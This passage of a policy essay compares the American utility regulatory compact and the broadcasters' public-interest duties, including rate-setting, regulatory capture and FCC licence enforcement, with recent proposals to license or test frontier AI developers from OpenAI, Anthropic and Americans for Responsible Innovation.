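# The Utility Regulatory Compact and Broadcast Public-Interest Duties as Models for Frontier AI Licences

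## What is the utility regulatory compact, and how well was it enforced?

American electricity companies and broadcasters have long had a kind of bargain with the government. Electricity companies got territories without competitors, broadcasters got radio frequencies, and both owed duties to the public in return. Some scholars, politicians and AI companies now describe advanced AI as a utility, or want the government to license the firms that build it. They mainly mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers make.

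A licence is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. It is a privilege because others are excluded, and it usually comes with conditions that give the holder duties other businesses do not have. The balance of privilege and duty varies widely. A driving licence excludes few people and promises no income. An electric utility's permission to operate has usually excluded every rival from a territory, and in exchange the government controls what the utility charges.

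### Duties older than the bargain

Lawyers and utility executives use the term "regulatory compact" for an exchange in which a utility accepts service duties and price control in return for a protected territory and the chance of a fair return on its investment. The duties are much older than the exchange. *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation And the Unrecognized Welfare State* (Cherry, 2001) explains that in medieval England, anyone who offered a service to the public at large, including blacksmiths, surgeons and innkeepers, had to charge reasonable prices, serve all comers and work with adequate care. These duties came with the occupation and were not negotiated. By the early nineteenth century, American courts had dropped them for most trades and kept them for businesses "affected with a public interest", where customers depended on the seller and competition could not protect them.

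The leading American case is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), which concerned grain storage in Chicago. Nine firms controlled the city's grain elevators, through which much of the Midwest's grain had to pass, and they agreed their charges among themselves. In 1871 Illinois capped what the elevators could charge for storage and required their operators to hold a licence. The firm of Munn and Scott ignored both rules, and a court fined it $100. The owners argued that the cap took their property without due process of law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on a seventeenth-century English judge, Lord Hale, for the principle that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private.

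Illinois could control Munn and Scott's prices even though it had offered them nothing in return, neither a franchise nor protection from competitors. This counts against the view that price control is always part of a bargain.

### Insull's offer

A businessman later proposed the regulatory compact. It rested on the idea of natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Railways had made the idea plausible. McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* describes the usual sequence, in which governments chartered rival lines that fought price wars until they ended in bankruptcy, merger or a cartel. Customers faced a monopoly anyway, after investors had paid for duplicate track. One response was antitrust law, which tries to restore competition. Another was public utility regulation, which accepts the single firm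 and tries to control it.

Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, argued for public control of electricity companies in a speech to his trade association on 7 June 1898 (reprinted in Bradley 2010, *The Insull Speech of 1898*). His argument was mostly about interest. An electricity company invests a lot relative to its annual sales, so interest is its main cost. Competition worries lenders, who charge more, and leads rivals to build duplicate plant. The rivals then merge, and customers pay for the extra interest and plant. An exclusive franchise would reassure lenders, so they would charge less. To make sure the public benefited, Insull wanted exclusive franchises "coupled with the conditions of public control", with charges fixed at cost plus a reasonable profit.

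Insull also wanted to prevent city ownership of power plants, a subject that takes up much of the speech. The historian McDonald (1958) writes in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* that the plan shocked Insull's contemporaries. Most utility executives opposed it at first but later came to support it. New York and Wisconsin set up powerful commissions in 1907, and the economic historian Werner Troesken counts nearly thirty states that created utility commissions between then and 1922.

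Scholars still dispute why the states agreed. An electricity company cannot move its wires once it has laid them, so a city council can press it for lower prices or bribes. *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* discusses a 2008 article by the economist John Neufeld, who suggests roughly that state commissions may have benefited everyone by protecting sunk investment from corrupt local politics. If that was their main effect, private utilities should have invested more once a state commission took over, but Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson found that they invested less. *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* reports that Lyon and Wilson attribute this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Capture fits the finding, but a regulator that kept prices low would also have reduced investment.

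### What each side got

A utility typically received an exclusive territory and the power of eminent domain, which let it run lines across other people's land. Before building a major plant or entering a territory, a company had to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which meant persuading the commission that the public needed the project. The requirement kept rivals out. It also let the commission refuse an incumbent's unnecessary plant. (Congress later borrowed the phrase for broadcast licences.)

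In return, the utility had a duty to serve. It had to supply everyone in its territory who asked and paid, and to expand its system to do so. Cherry notes that this duty could hold even where the rates did not cover the cost. An ordinary firm can drop an unprofitable customer, but a utility could not withdraw a service without the government's prior approval. It also had a duty of nondiscrimination, which meant offering similar customers the same service on the same terms. Households and factories could still pay different rates, because regulators treat them as different classes. This model is still the norm. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) estimates that private utilities deliver about 70% of American electricity.

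### How a commission sets the price

A commission works out how much revenue the utility needs in a year, then divides by expected sales. In the version that NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, the state regulators' own training guide, sets out, the sum is:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The regulator lets the utility earn a return on its rate base, which is the value of the capital invested in power stations, lines and substations, minus the depreciation already charged. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

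Suppose a utility has operating costs of $200 million, depreciation of $40 million and taxes of $30 million. The commission allows a 9% return on the utility's $1 billion rate base, which adds $90 million. The utility may plan to collect $360 million. If it sells 3 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. NARUC describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)". If sales fall short or costs overrun, shareholders bear the difference until the next rate case, the hearing at which the commission resets prices.

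Under this formula, the utility recovers its operating costs without profit but earns a return on its capital. If it adds $100 million of plant, its allowed return rises by $9 million a year, and the price rises to 12.3 cents before any extra depreciation or tax. Shareholders gain if the company can raise the capital for less than the allowed return. At 7%, for example, the new plant costs $7 million a year to finance and brings in $9 million.

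Averch and Johnson (1962) based their argument on that gap. Let r be the true cost of capital, w the wage and s the allowed return. A cost-minimising firm adds equipment until the extra output from capital, relative to the extra output from labour, equals r/w. When s is above r, the regulated firm continues until the ratio falls to (r − α)/w, where α is positive. It behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, and so uses too much. Averch and Johnson added that such a firm has a reason to expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, because the plant there enlarges the rate base, and that it may drive out cheaper producers. The effect depends on s exceeding r. If a commission sets the return too low, the utility does not want to build.

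Commissions have some defence against padding. Jamison's *Rate of Return* describes two common tests. An investment must be prudent, meaning a reasonable way to keep costs down, and it must be "used and useful" in providing the service. Both tests require the regulator to know a good deal about what the company needed, but the company knows more about this than the regulator does.

Courts long made rate-setting harder by insisting that utilities earn a return on the "fair value" of their property. As Jamison points out, this is circular, because a utility's value depends on the prices the regulator lets it charge. The Supreme Court avoided this circularity in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). Hope, a West Virginia gas company, claimed a rate base of about $66 million and a return of 8%. The commission counted what the company had actually spent, less depreciation, which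 came to about $34 million. It allowed a 6.5% return and ordered Hope to cut its rates by about $3.6 million a year. The Court upheld the order. Justice William Douglas wrote that rates should be judged by their result, not by the method used to set them. Rates were lawful if the company could cover its costs, keep its credit and attract capital, and its shareholders earned about what they would in businesses of similar risk. Investors are therefore entitled to a minimum return on the company as a whole, but not on any particular asset.

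### Did regulation hold prices down?

Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) was the first statistical test of whether state regulation lowered electricity prices, as most economists had assumed for half a century. Regulation had spread unevenly, and about a third of the states still had none around 1920, so Stigler and Friedland compared prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s, adjusting for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and cheap hydropower. They found a difference of less than 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

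Stigler and Friedland's famous estimate of regulation's effect was too small. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago colleague of Stigler's, reanalysed the original data and reported the outcome in an essay in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which shrank the estimate tenfold, and had used common instead of natural logarithms, which shrank it by a further factor of 2.3. With both errors corrected, regulation was associated with prices about a quarter lower and output more than 50% higher. The corrected estimate was still statistically weak, so the data cannot rule out a large benefit or none at all, and they never showed that regulation failed.

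By the time of the correction, economists had moved on to Stigler's 1971 argument that industries acquire regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". Coglianese notes that the article does not contain the words "regulatory capture", although writers on capture almost always cite it. Utilities can capture their regulators because a utility has millions of dollars at stake and reads every rate filing, while each customer has only a few dollars a year at stake and so has no reason to read one.

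*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) uses four decades of rate cases for the major American electricity and gas utilities to compare the return on equity (shareholders' money) that commissions approved with estimates of what investors required. Over the past three decades, the approved return was one to five percentage points higher. It rose quickly when the cost of capital rose but came down slowly when the cost of capital fell, partly because utilities choose when to ask for a new rate case and delay while the old rate suits them. Commissions also tended to approve round numbers, even though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

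Commissions enforced a limit on utilities' profits but set it too high. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated that the excess cost customers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the benchmark. They also found some support for the Averch–Johnson effect, the tendency of utilities to overbuild when their allowed return is generous, which earlier studies had struggled to detect. One extra percentage point of return was associated with 3–4% more capital, or 2–4% in the 2026 version of the paper. But most of the $7 billion came directly from the generous return, and only a little from surplus plant.

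### Going around the commission

Some of the worst failures happened beyond the reach of state commissions. In the 1920s, Insull and other promoters stacked holding companies on top of local utilities. A commission could examine a local utility's books but had little power over a parent company in another state. The parent could sell its subsidiary engineering, management and finance at inflated prices, which went into the formula above as operating costs. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity business. Insull's group collapsed that year and ruined many small shareholders, though juries later acquitted him of fraud and related charges. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which put the holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission and led to the break-up of most of the large groups.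 Congress repealed the act in 2005.

A cruder case took place in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates put about $60 million between 2017 and 2020 into a nonprofit group that the politician Larry Householder secretly controlled. Householder used the money to become speaker of the Ohio House in 2019, and then to pass and defend House Bill 6, which became law that year and made electricity customers pay about $1.3 billion, mostly to keep two nuclear plants open. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy accepted a $230 million penalty and admitted paying $4.3 million to a company belonging to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of the state utility commission. Randazzo denied the charges that followed and died in 2024 before trial. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, the judge sentenced him to 20 years, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction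 in May 2025. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, and in November 2025 the commission ordered FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities to pay about $250 million in penalties and refunds.

The FBI and federal prosecutors made the breakthrough in the case. The subsidy did not need the commission's approval because the legislature wrote it into law.

### Contract or metaphor

In the 1990s, a great deal of money came to depend on whether the compact was a real contract. Gas-fired plants had become cheap, and federal and state governments were opening electricity to competing sellers. Many utilities still had expensive plants, often nuclear, which they had expected captive customers to pay off over decades. A stranded cost is past investment that a firm can no longer recover because competition, technology or policy has changed. In the example above, if competition pushed the price from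 12 cents to 9 and sales stayed the same, revenue would fall to $270 million and the utility would lose its entire $90 million return. In 1995, the rating agency Moody's estimated stranded costs nationwide at about $135 billion.

J. Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber argued, in a 1996 article and a 1997 book, that the state owed utilities compensation if it removed their protection from competition but kept their duty to serve. Utilities had built plants to meet that duty, and had accepted a cap on profits in good years because the state kept competitors out. Sidak and Spulber considered the change both a breach of contract and a taking of property for which the Constitution required compensation.

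Judges had used similar language. In *Jersey Central Power & Light Company*, a federal appeals court in 1987 heard the case of a New Jersey utility that wanted to earn a return on money it had spent on a cancelled nuclear plant. Judge Robert Bork wrote for the majority that the utility deserved a hearing on whether its rates met the *Hope* standard, and four judges dissented. Judge Kenneth Starr agreed with Bork and added that the utility business was "a compact of sorts".

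Critics such as the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp replied that courts do not recognise a promise of monopoly unless the state clearly made one, a rule that dates from an 1837 dispute over toll bridges. According to Cherry's history, the early city franchises were contracts that courts could enforce. When state statutes replaced the franchises, the relationship usually stopped being a contract in law, but economists kept calling it one.

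The hardest precedent for the utilities to overcome was *Market Street Railway* (1945). A San Francisco streetcar company was losing riders and money, and California's commission cut its fare from seven cents to six anyway. The Supreme Court allowed the cut, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the Constitution could not be used "to restore values that have been lost by the operation of economic forces". Sidak and Spulber answered that cars and buses had ruined the streetcars, whereas in the 1990s the government itself was removing the utilities' protection. That distinction is fair, but it does not fully make their case. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the Court had let Pennsylvania refuse utilities any recovery of prudent spending on nuclear plants they never finished, because the companies as a whole remained financially sound.

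Legislatures and commissions let the utilities recover most of their money regardless. Opponents told the federal regulator, FERC, that there was no industry-wide problem, since wholesale sales were a small part of the utilities' business. FERC still allowed recovery of wholesale stranded costs where a utility had reasonably expected to go on serving the customer. Most states that opened their retail markets added a charge to customers' bills for the same purpose. Although some of their claims were too strong, the critics seem to me to have had the better legal case, at least where no statute or franchise contained an explicit promise.

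### Data centres and the duty to serve

AI companies are already part of this system as customers. *The Hidden Regulators*, a study from New York University's CSMaP, points out that state commissions do not regulate data centres directly, but influence where they go and what they pay by regulating the utilities that supply them. The old duty obliges a utility to build for whoever asks, but a single data centre can now need as much new investment as a whole class of existing customers. If it then shrinks or never opens, other customers would be left with the stranded cost. By early 2026, 27 states had bills pending on such large loads, according to Glosser's *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (2026). Under Idaho's House Bill 911, effective July 2026, a utility may serve a new load above 50 megawatts only under a contract that the commission has approved.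 The customer must pay the full cost of the plant and lines it makes necessary, pass a "no harm" test and post security against stranded costs. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026) argues that regulators must accommodate the demand, but that they owe this to the public interest and need not do it on the AI companies' terms.

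## What did broadcasters owe for their licences, and what became of those duties?

Broadcasters made a looser bargain than electricity companies did. The government gave a station free, exclusive use of a frequency for a fixed term. In return, the station had to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", known as the public interest standard. Congress set these terms in the Radio Act of 1927 and kept them in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and still governs broadcasting.

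Congress acted because stations began to interfere with one another's broadcasts after a court challenge in 1926 ended the Commerce Department's control of the airwaves. *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) describes the argument over what should come next. Religious, educational and labour groups wanted stations to be common carriers, which would have to sell airtime to anyone. Commercial stations wanted to choose their own programmes. Congress let them choose, but to compensate everyone the government kept off the air, it made each station a public trustee, a temporary holder of a public resource who must use it for the public.

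Neither act defined the public interest. The economist Thomas Hazlett says in *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast debate, that Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the 1927 act, later described the phrase as the loosest standard courts would accept. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman who has since used this history to argue against AI licences, called it "a pretty malleable concept".

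### How this differed from a utility's bargain

The law treated broadcasters mostly as competitive enterprises, though people often speak of them as a kind of utility. The confusion is old. *Regulation of Radio Broadcasting*, a law review comment on the FCC's 1941 rules for networks, has the subtitle "Competitive Enterprise or Public Utility?" A licence gave a station exclusive use of a frequency but no protection from competitors. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), a station near Dubuque, Iowa, objected that a new rival would ruin it. The Supreme Court held that the FCC did not have to protect the existing station, because Congress meant stations to "survive or succumb" by their ability to attract an audience.

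The FCC did not control prices either. Stations charged advertisers what they liked, though in the 1970s Congress entitled political candidates to a station's lowest rate shortly before elections. No one promised stations a fair return. Under the 1934 act a broadcaster is not a common carrier, so it can turn away programmes and customers. Section 326 also bars the FCC from censorship.

That last rule made the bargain hard to enforce. A utility commission can check whether a house has electricity and what the owner paid for it, but the FCC had to decide whether a station's programmes served the public, without telling the station what to broadcast.

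For a time the FCC gave broadcasters something like a utility's protection. Hazlett points out that in the 1960s the FCC held back cable television to preserve broadcasters' profits, on the theory that those profits paid for public service.

### Scarcity

The government cannot license newspapers, so it needed a reason to treat stations differently. In *NBC v. United States*, the Supreme Court (1943) upheld the FCC's network rules and held that the agency's powers went beyond engineering. The Court relied on the scarcity rationale, the argument that the government may regulate broadcasters more than newspapers because frequencies are limited.

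The rationale faced a harder test over the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 FCC policy that required stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC, holding that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters and that no one had shown scarcity to be "entirely a thing of the past". Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

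The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the premise in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. Coase argued that land, labour and newsprint are scarce too, and prices decide who gets them. The government could define rights to frequencies, sell them and let the owners trade. Interference would then be a dispute between neighbours, like trespass. Later events support Coase on the economics. In an auction that closed in 2017, mobile companies and others paid $19.8 billion for television spectrum, and $10.05 billion of that went to the broadcasters who gave it up, according to a May 2026 FCC notice.

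Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who debated Hazlett, replies that the government itself decides how many stations can exist. It could double the number of television licences by making channels 3 megahertz wide instead of 6. Feld concludes that a licence is unlike a plot of land or a bar of gold, because the government creates the shortage and then chooses who may speak. This is a better argument than physical scarcity, and it justifies some duty to the people left out. But it does not explain why the duty should involve supervising programmes. A city also limits the number of building plots when it draws their boundaries, without gaining any say over what the owners print there.

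### Brinkley and the Blue Book

The first well-known station to lose its licence over its programmes was KFKB in Kansas. Its owner, John Brinkley, was famous for implanting goat glands in men to restore their virility. On air, he read out letters from sick listeners, diagnosed them without seeing them and prescribed medicines by number. The druggists who sold the medicines paid him a share. The Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, refused to renew the licence in 1930. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1931, ruling that it was not censorship because the commission had reviewed past broadcasts and had not screened any in advance. Brinkley continued to broadcast from Mexico.

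The court's distinction made enforcement possible, but it is thin, because a station that expects its programmes to be judged at renewal has a reason to censor itself before then.

The FCC at first made little use of the power. Its former general counsel Max Paglin, quoted by Brotman, recalled that in its first decade it approved renewals in batches after engineering, legal and accounting checks. By the mid-1940s it was weighing a station's overall record, though not particular broadcasts, according to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946). In March 1946 the FCC published a report, known as the Blue Book, that compared what stations had promised in their applications with what they broadcast. The FCC proposed to consider a station's unsponsored programmes, local live programmes, discussion of public issues, and amount of advertising when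 deciding whether to renew its licence.

The National Association of Broadcasters denounced the Blue Book as censorship. The FCC never took away a licence under it. The Blue Book criticised, among others, the Hearst company's Baltimore station, WBAL. Two journalists, Drew Pearson and Robert Allen, applied to take over the station's frequency, but the FCC renewed Hearst's licence in 1951.

### The viewers of Jackson, Mississippi

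WLBT was a television station in Jackson whose main service area was about 45% Black. Complaints about the station went back to 1955, when a lawyer for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, appeared on a network programme. Viewers accused WLBT of cutting the programme off and putting up a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". The station also promoted segregation on the air and refused requests to broadcast the other side.

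When the licence came up for renewal in 1964, the United Church of Christ's communications office, led by the minister Everett Parker, petitioned the FCC to refuse it. Two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, joined the petition. Volunteers had watched the station for a week and recorded what it showed. In 1965 the FCC held that the petitioners had no right to take part. At the time, only people with a financial stake, such as rival stations, or those affected by electrical interference could formally contest a licence. Because of the complaints, the FCC renewed the licence for only one year, on condition that the station improve its conduct, but it held no hearing.

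The petitioners appealed. In 1966 Judge Warren Burger, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could challenge a renewal, and ordered a hearing. The FCC held one, put much of the burden of proof on the viewers and in 1968 renewed the licence for a full term. The viewers appealed again. In 1969 Burger's court found the FCC's handling of the evidence beyond repair, cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group with Black and white directors began running the station in 1971. The FCC took until the end of the decade to choose a permanent owner, a company that Henry chaired.

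So the best-known enforcement of the public interest standard came from viewers and a court, against a regulator that had twice renewed the licence. The ruling gave other audiences some leverage even where no station lost its licence. In 1969, for example, groups in Texarkana dropped a petition after the station KTAL promised changes, including hiring Black reporters.

Few stations ever lost their licences. In two surveys for the *Journal of Broadcasting* (1970 and 1980), Frederic Weiss and colleagues counted about 140 that did between 1934 and 1978, through revocation or refusal to renew. By the end of that period, some 9,000 stations held three-year licences, so about 3,000 came up for renewal each year. Stations lost their licences more often for misleading the FCC than for poor programming. Exceptions included Star Stations, which lost its licences in 1975. Suhr, in *In Defense of the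 FCC's Goal of Viewpoint Diversity*, recounts that its owner had ordered favourable news about one Senate candidate and negative stories about the opponent.

### How the duties weakened

The public interest standard itself never changed. The FCC and Congress removed the means of applying it.

| Means of enforcement | At its strongest | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Community surveys ("ascertainment") | Stations had to interview local leaders and residents about local problems and plan programmes in response | The FCC ended this for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984 |
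| Programming guidelines | A television station needed 10% non-entertainment programming, 5% local and 5% news and public affairs (the categories could overlap), or its renewal went to the full commission | The FCC ended the radio guidelines in 1981 and the television ones in 1984 |
| Fairness Doctrine | Stations had to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views | The FCC abolished it in 1987 |
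| Length of licence | Three years | Congress raised it to five years for television and seven for radio in 1981, then to eight for both in 1996 |
| Rival applicants | The FCC compared the existing station with anyone else who applied for its frequency | Since 1996 the FCC can consider rivals only after it has refused a renewal |

The reasons varied by change. Competition was the main argument for dropping the surveys and guidelines. With thousands of radio stations on the air by 1980, the FCC expected them to serve their audiences without instructions. Support for this went beyond the Reagan administration. A commission under a Democratic chairman, Charles Ferris, proposed the radio changes in 1979 and adopted them days before Reagan took office.

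Free speech was the strongest argument against the Fairness Doctrine. In a 1985 report, the FCC concluded that stations were avoiding controversial subjects because covering them invited demands for reply time. Politicians had also exploited the doctrine. *Camelot and misuse of the public interest*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, recounts how the former CBS News executive Fred Friendly traced the *Red Lion* complaint to a Democratic campaign to harass right-wing stations. The party raised about $200,000 for the campaign in 1964, which reportedly produced 1,700 free broadcasts. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC dropped the doctrine that August. Some conservatives, including the activist Phyllis Schlafly, had wanted to keep it.

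Industry pressure best explains the longer terms and the protection from rivals. Neither change did much for free speech. In 1969 the FCC gave the Boston channel of an established station, WHDH, to a competing applicant. The case had unusual features, but it alarmed owners whose stations were worth millions, and the NAB lobbied for years for safer renewals. The industry did have a fair complaint that comparing applicants could take a decade and that some rivals applied only in the hope that the station would pay them to withdraw.

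Viewers kept the right they had won in Jackson, but they could now use it only once every eight years instead of every three. Stations no longer had to keep the detailed programme logs that might have proved the viewers' case, only a quarterly list of the local issues they had covered and the programmes that covered them.

Broadcasters' duties to children, by contrast, became more specific. In the Children's Television Act of 1990, Congress capped advertising during children's programmes and told the FCC to consider at renewal whether a station had served children's educational needs. The Act set no minimum hours, and some stations listed cartoons such as *The Jetsons* as educational. In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours a week, which anyone could count, of programmes designed to educate children, with rules on their length and time of day. In 2007 the Spanish-language broadcaster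 Univision agreed to pay $24 million after its stations had counted a soap opera towards the three hours. The FCC loosened the scheduling rules in 2019 but kept an annual total of 156 hours. An hours requirement cannot guarantee good programmes, but the FCC could enforce it without judging a station's opinions.

### The revival

Brendan Carr, who became FCC chairman in January 2025, set out to enforce the broader standard again. He reopened a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris. In September 2025, after ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of activist Charlie Kirk, Carr told broadcasters "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" (Inserra 2026, *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*).

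On 27 April 2026 President Trump called on ABC to fire Kimmel over a different joke. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's parent company, Disney, to file for renewal of all eight of its television licences within 30 days. The licences had between two and five years left to run, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026). The FCC's stated reason was an investigation into whether Disney's diversity policies involved unlawful discrimination. It added that early renewal would let it check whether the stations were meeting their public interest obligations "more broadly".

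This was the first use of the early-renewal power against a major broadcaster in half a century. Many accounts call it the first against any broadcaster, but the FCC had used the power a day earlier against Bridge News, which owns many low-power stations, in an inquiry into possible unauthorised transfers of control. *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026) also covers that case.

Disney filed under protest on 28 May, the same day the FCC published its fullest case in a notice on public interest duties. The FCC argues that broadcasters accept a duty to their communities in exchange for exclusive use of a channel, which the government gives them free although spectrum sells for billions at auction. It says that it weakened only the formal procedures in the 1980s, not the duty itself, and that it may respond to failures with fines, short renewals, early reviews or hearings. Suhr, a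 lawyer who has filed several complaints with the FCC, adds that Newton Minow, the FCC chairman under President Kennedy, threatened broadcasters in similar terms, and that promoting a range of viewpoints is an old FCC goal.

The history in the notice is largely accurate, but the word "free" needs qualifying because most present owners bought their stations at a price that included the value of the licence. Disney, for example, got all eight of its stations when it bought ABC's parent company in 1996 for about $19 billion.

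Some critics deny that broadcasters owe a general duty at all. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues this in its *Comments to the FCC Regarding Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations*, a response to an earlier FCC notice. Under section 307 of the Communications Act, the FCC grants a licence if doing so will serve the public interest. ITIF reads this as binding the Commission when it makes the grant, without putting a continuing duty on the station. That is a fair reading of section 307, but it is harder to reconcile with section 309(k), which requires the FCC to decide at renewal whether "the station has served the public interest" during its last term. Even if a station has no separate duty that the FCC can enforce during the term, its conduct still counts when the licence expires. This makes the decision to bring the expiry review forward more important.

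Others accept the duty but object to how Carr uses it. Brookings' *The Trump FCC is leveraging public trust for political gain* (2026) concedes that no one has a right to a licence, but argues that the government cannot require friendly coverage as a condition of keeping one. Feld, who supports the public interest standard, thinks the safeguards around it have failed, above all the FCC's independence from the president. Feld also doubts that abolishing the standard would end the pressure, since the administration has won concessions from media and advertising companies through merger reviews too.

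Disney sued in August. Carr replied that the FCC had not yet decided anything, as Hearn (2026) reported in *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington rejected that argument and blocked the early review. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that AliKhan counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She found that the review was probably unlawful retaliation, and that the threat alone could silence a broadcaster. As examples, ABC's lawyers had said that the talk show *The View* stopped hosting political candidates before the 2026 elections, and that Kimmel's interview with a Senate candidate went on YouTube instead of television.

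The ruling leaves the public trustee model in place. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), AliKhan accepted that the FCC may enforce the law, but not to punish speech it dislikes. Kunzelman and Bedayn noted in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that the judge also refused ABC's request for a wider ban on informal threats, because the network had not specified what those threats might be. Butts reported on 30 November in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (2026) that Carr says the FCC will appeal. Even if the appeal fails, the first ABC licences come up for ordinary review in October 2028.

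## Who proposes such a bargain for frontier AI, and on what terms?

Proposals for frontier AI borrow different terms from the two older bargains. Some would make developers pass safety checks before releasing a model. Others would make them treat business customers equally, as railways and power companies must. A few would shield developers from certain lawsuits or state laws if they accept oversight. None of the leading proposals offers a developer an exclusive franchise in return for service duties, the exchange at the centre of Insull's plan for electricity.

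### Safety licences

The best-known request for licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman offered no service duties and asked for no protected market, so a developer would have gained only permission to operate. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

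OpenAI now accepts compulsory testing of frontier models but not a requirement for permission to release them. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would run the tests and recommend fixes, but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would also publish their safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, guard unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers. With this framework in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

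The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that OpenAI specifies the override of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. The objection has merit, because the evaluations would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI sets no date for that.

In 2026 Altman said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", and *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) starts from that remark. But the seven requirements in OpenAI's proposed national framework all concern safety and accountability for it. None would limit the company's prices, require it to supply customers it would rather refuse, or stop it from withdrawing a model that people had come to depend on. Altman's comparison is about how widely people might use AI, and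 OpenAI has not offered to accept the duties of an electricity company.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan closer to a licence than OpenAI's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the plan proposed testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

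In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the bill, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could stop a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

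The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let officials halt a model's development or recall it from service before going to court. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, such an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Acting first matters most when a dangerous model is already in use, since it could do damage while a judge considers the case.

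ARI's plan covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The government would set minimum safety standards, which could never fall below the level already reached. Its examiners would supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI had automated their own research, and would report any material change within four business days. The rules would apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

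Developers would get little in exchange. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy any equally strict or weaker state rule on the same conduct, but it would not protect developers from lawsuits. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI does not call this a licence, and a developer would not need permission to begin work.

### Utility-style duties

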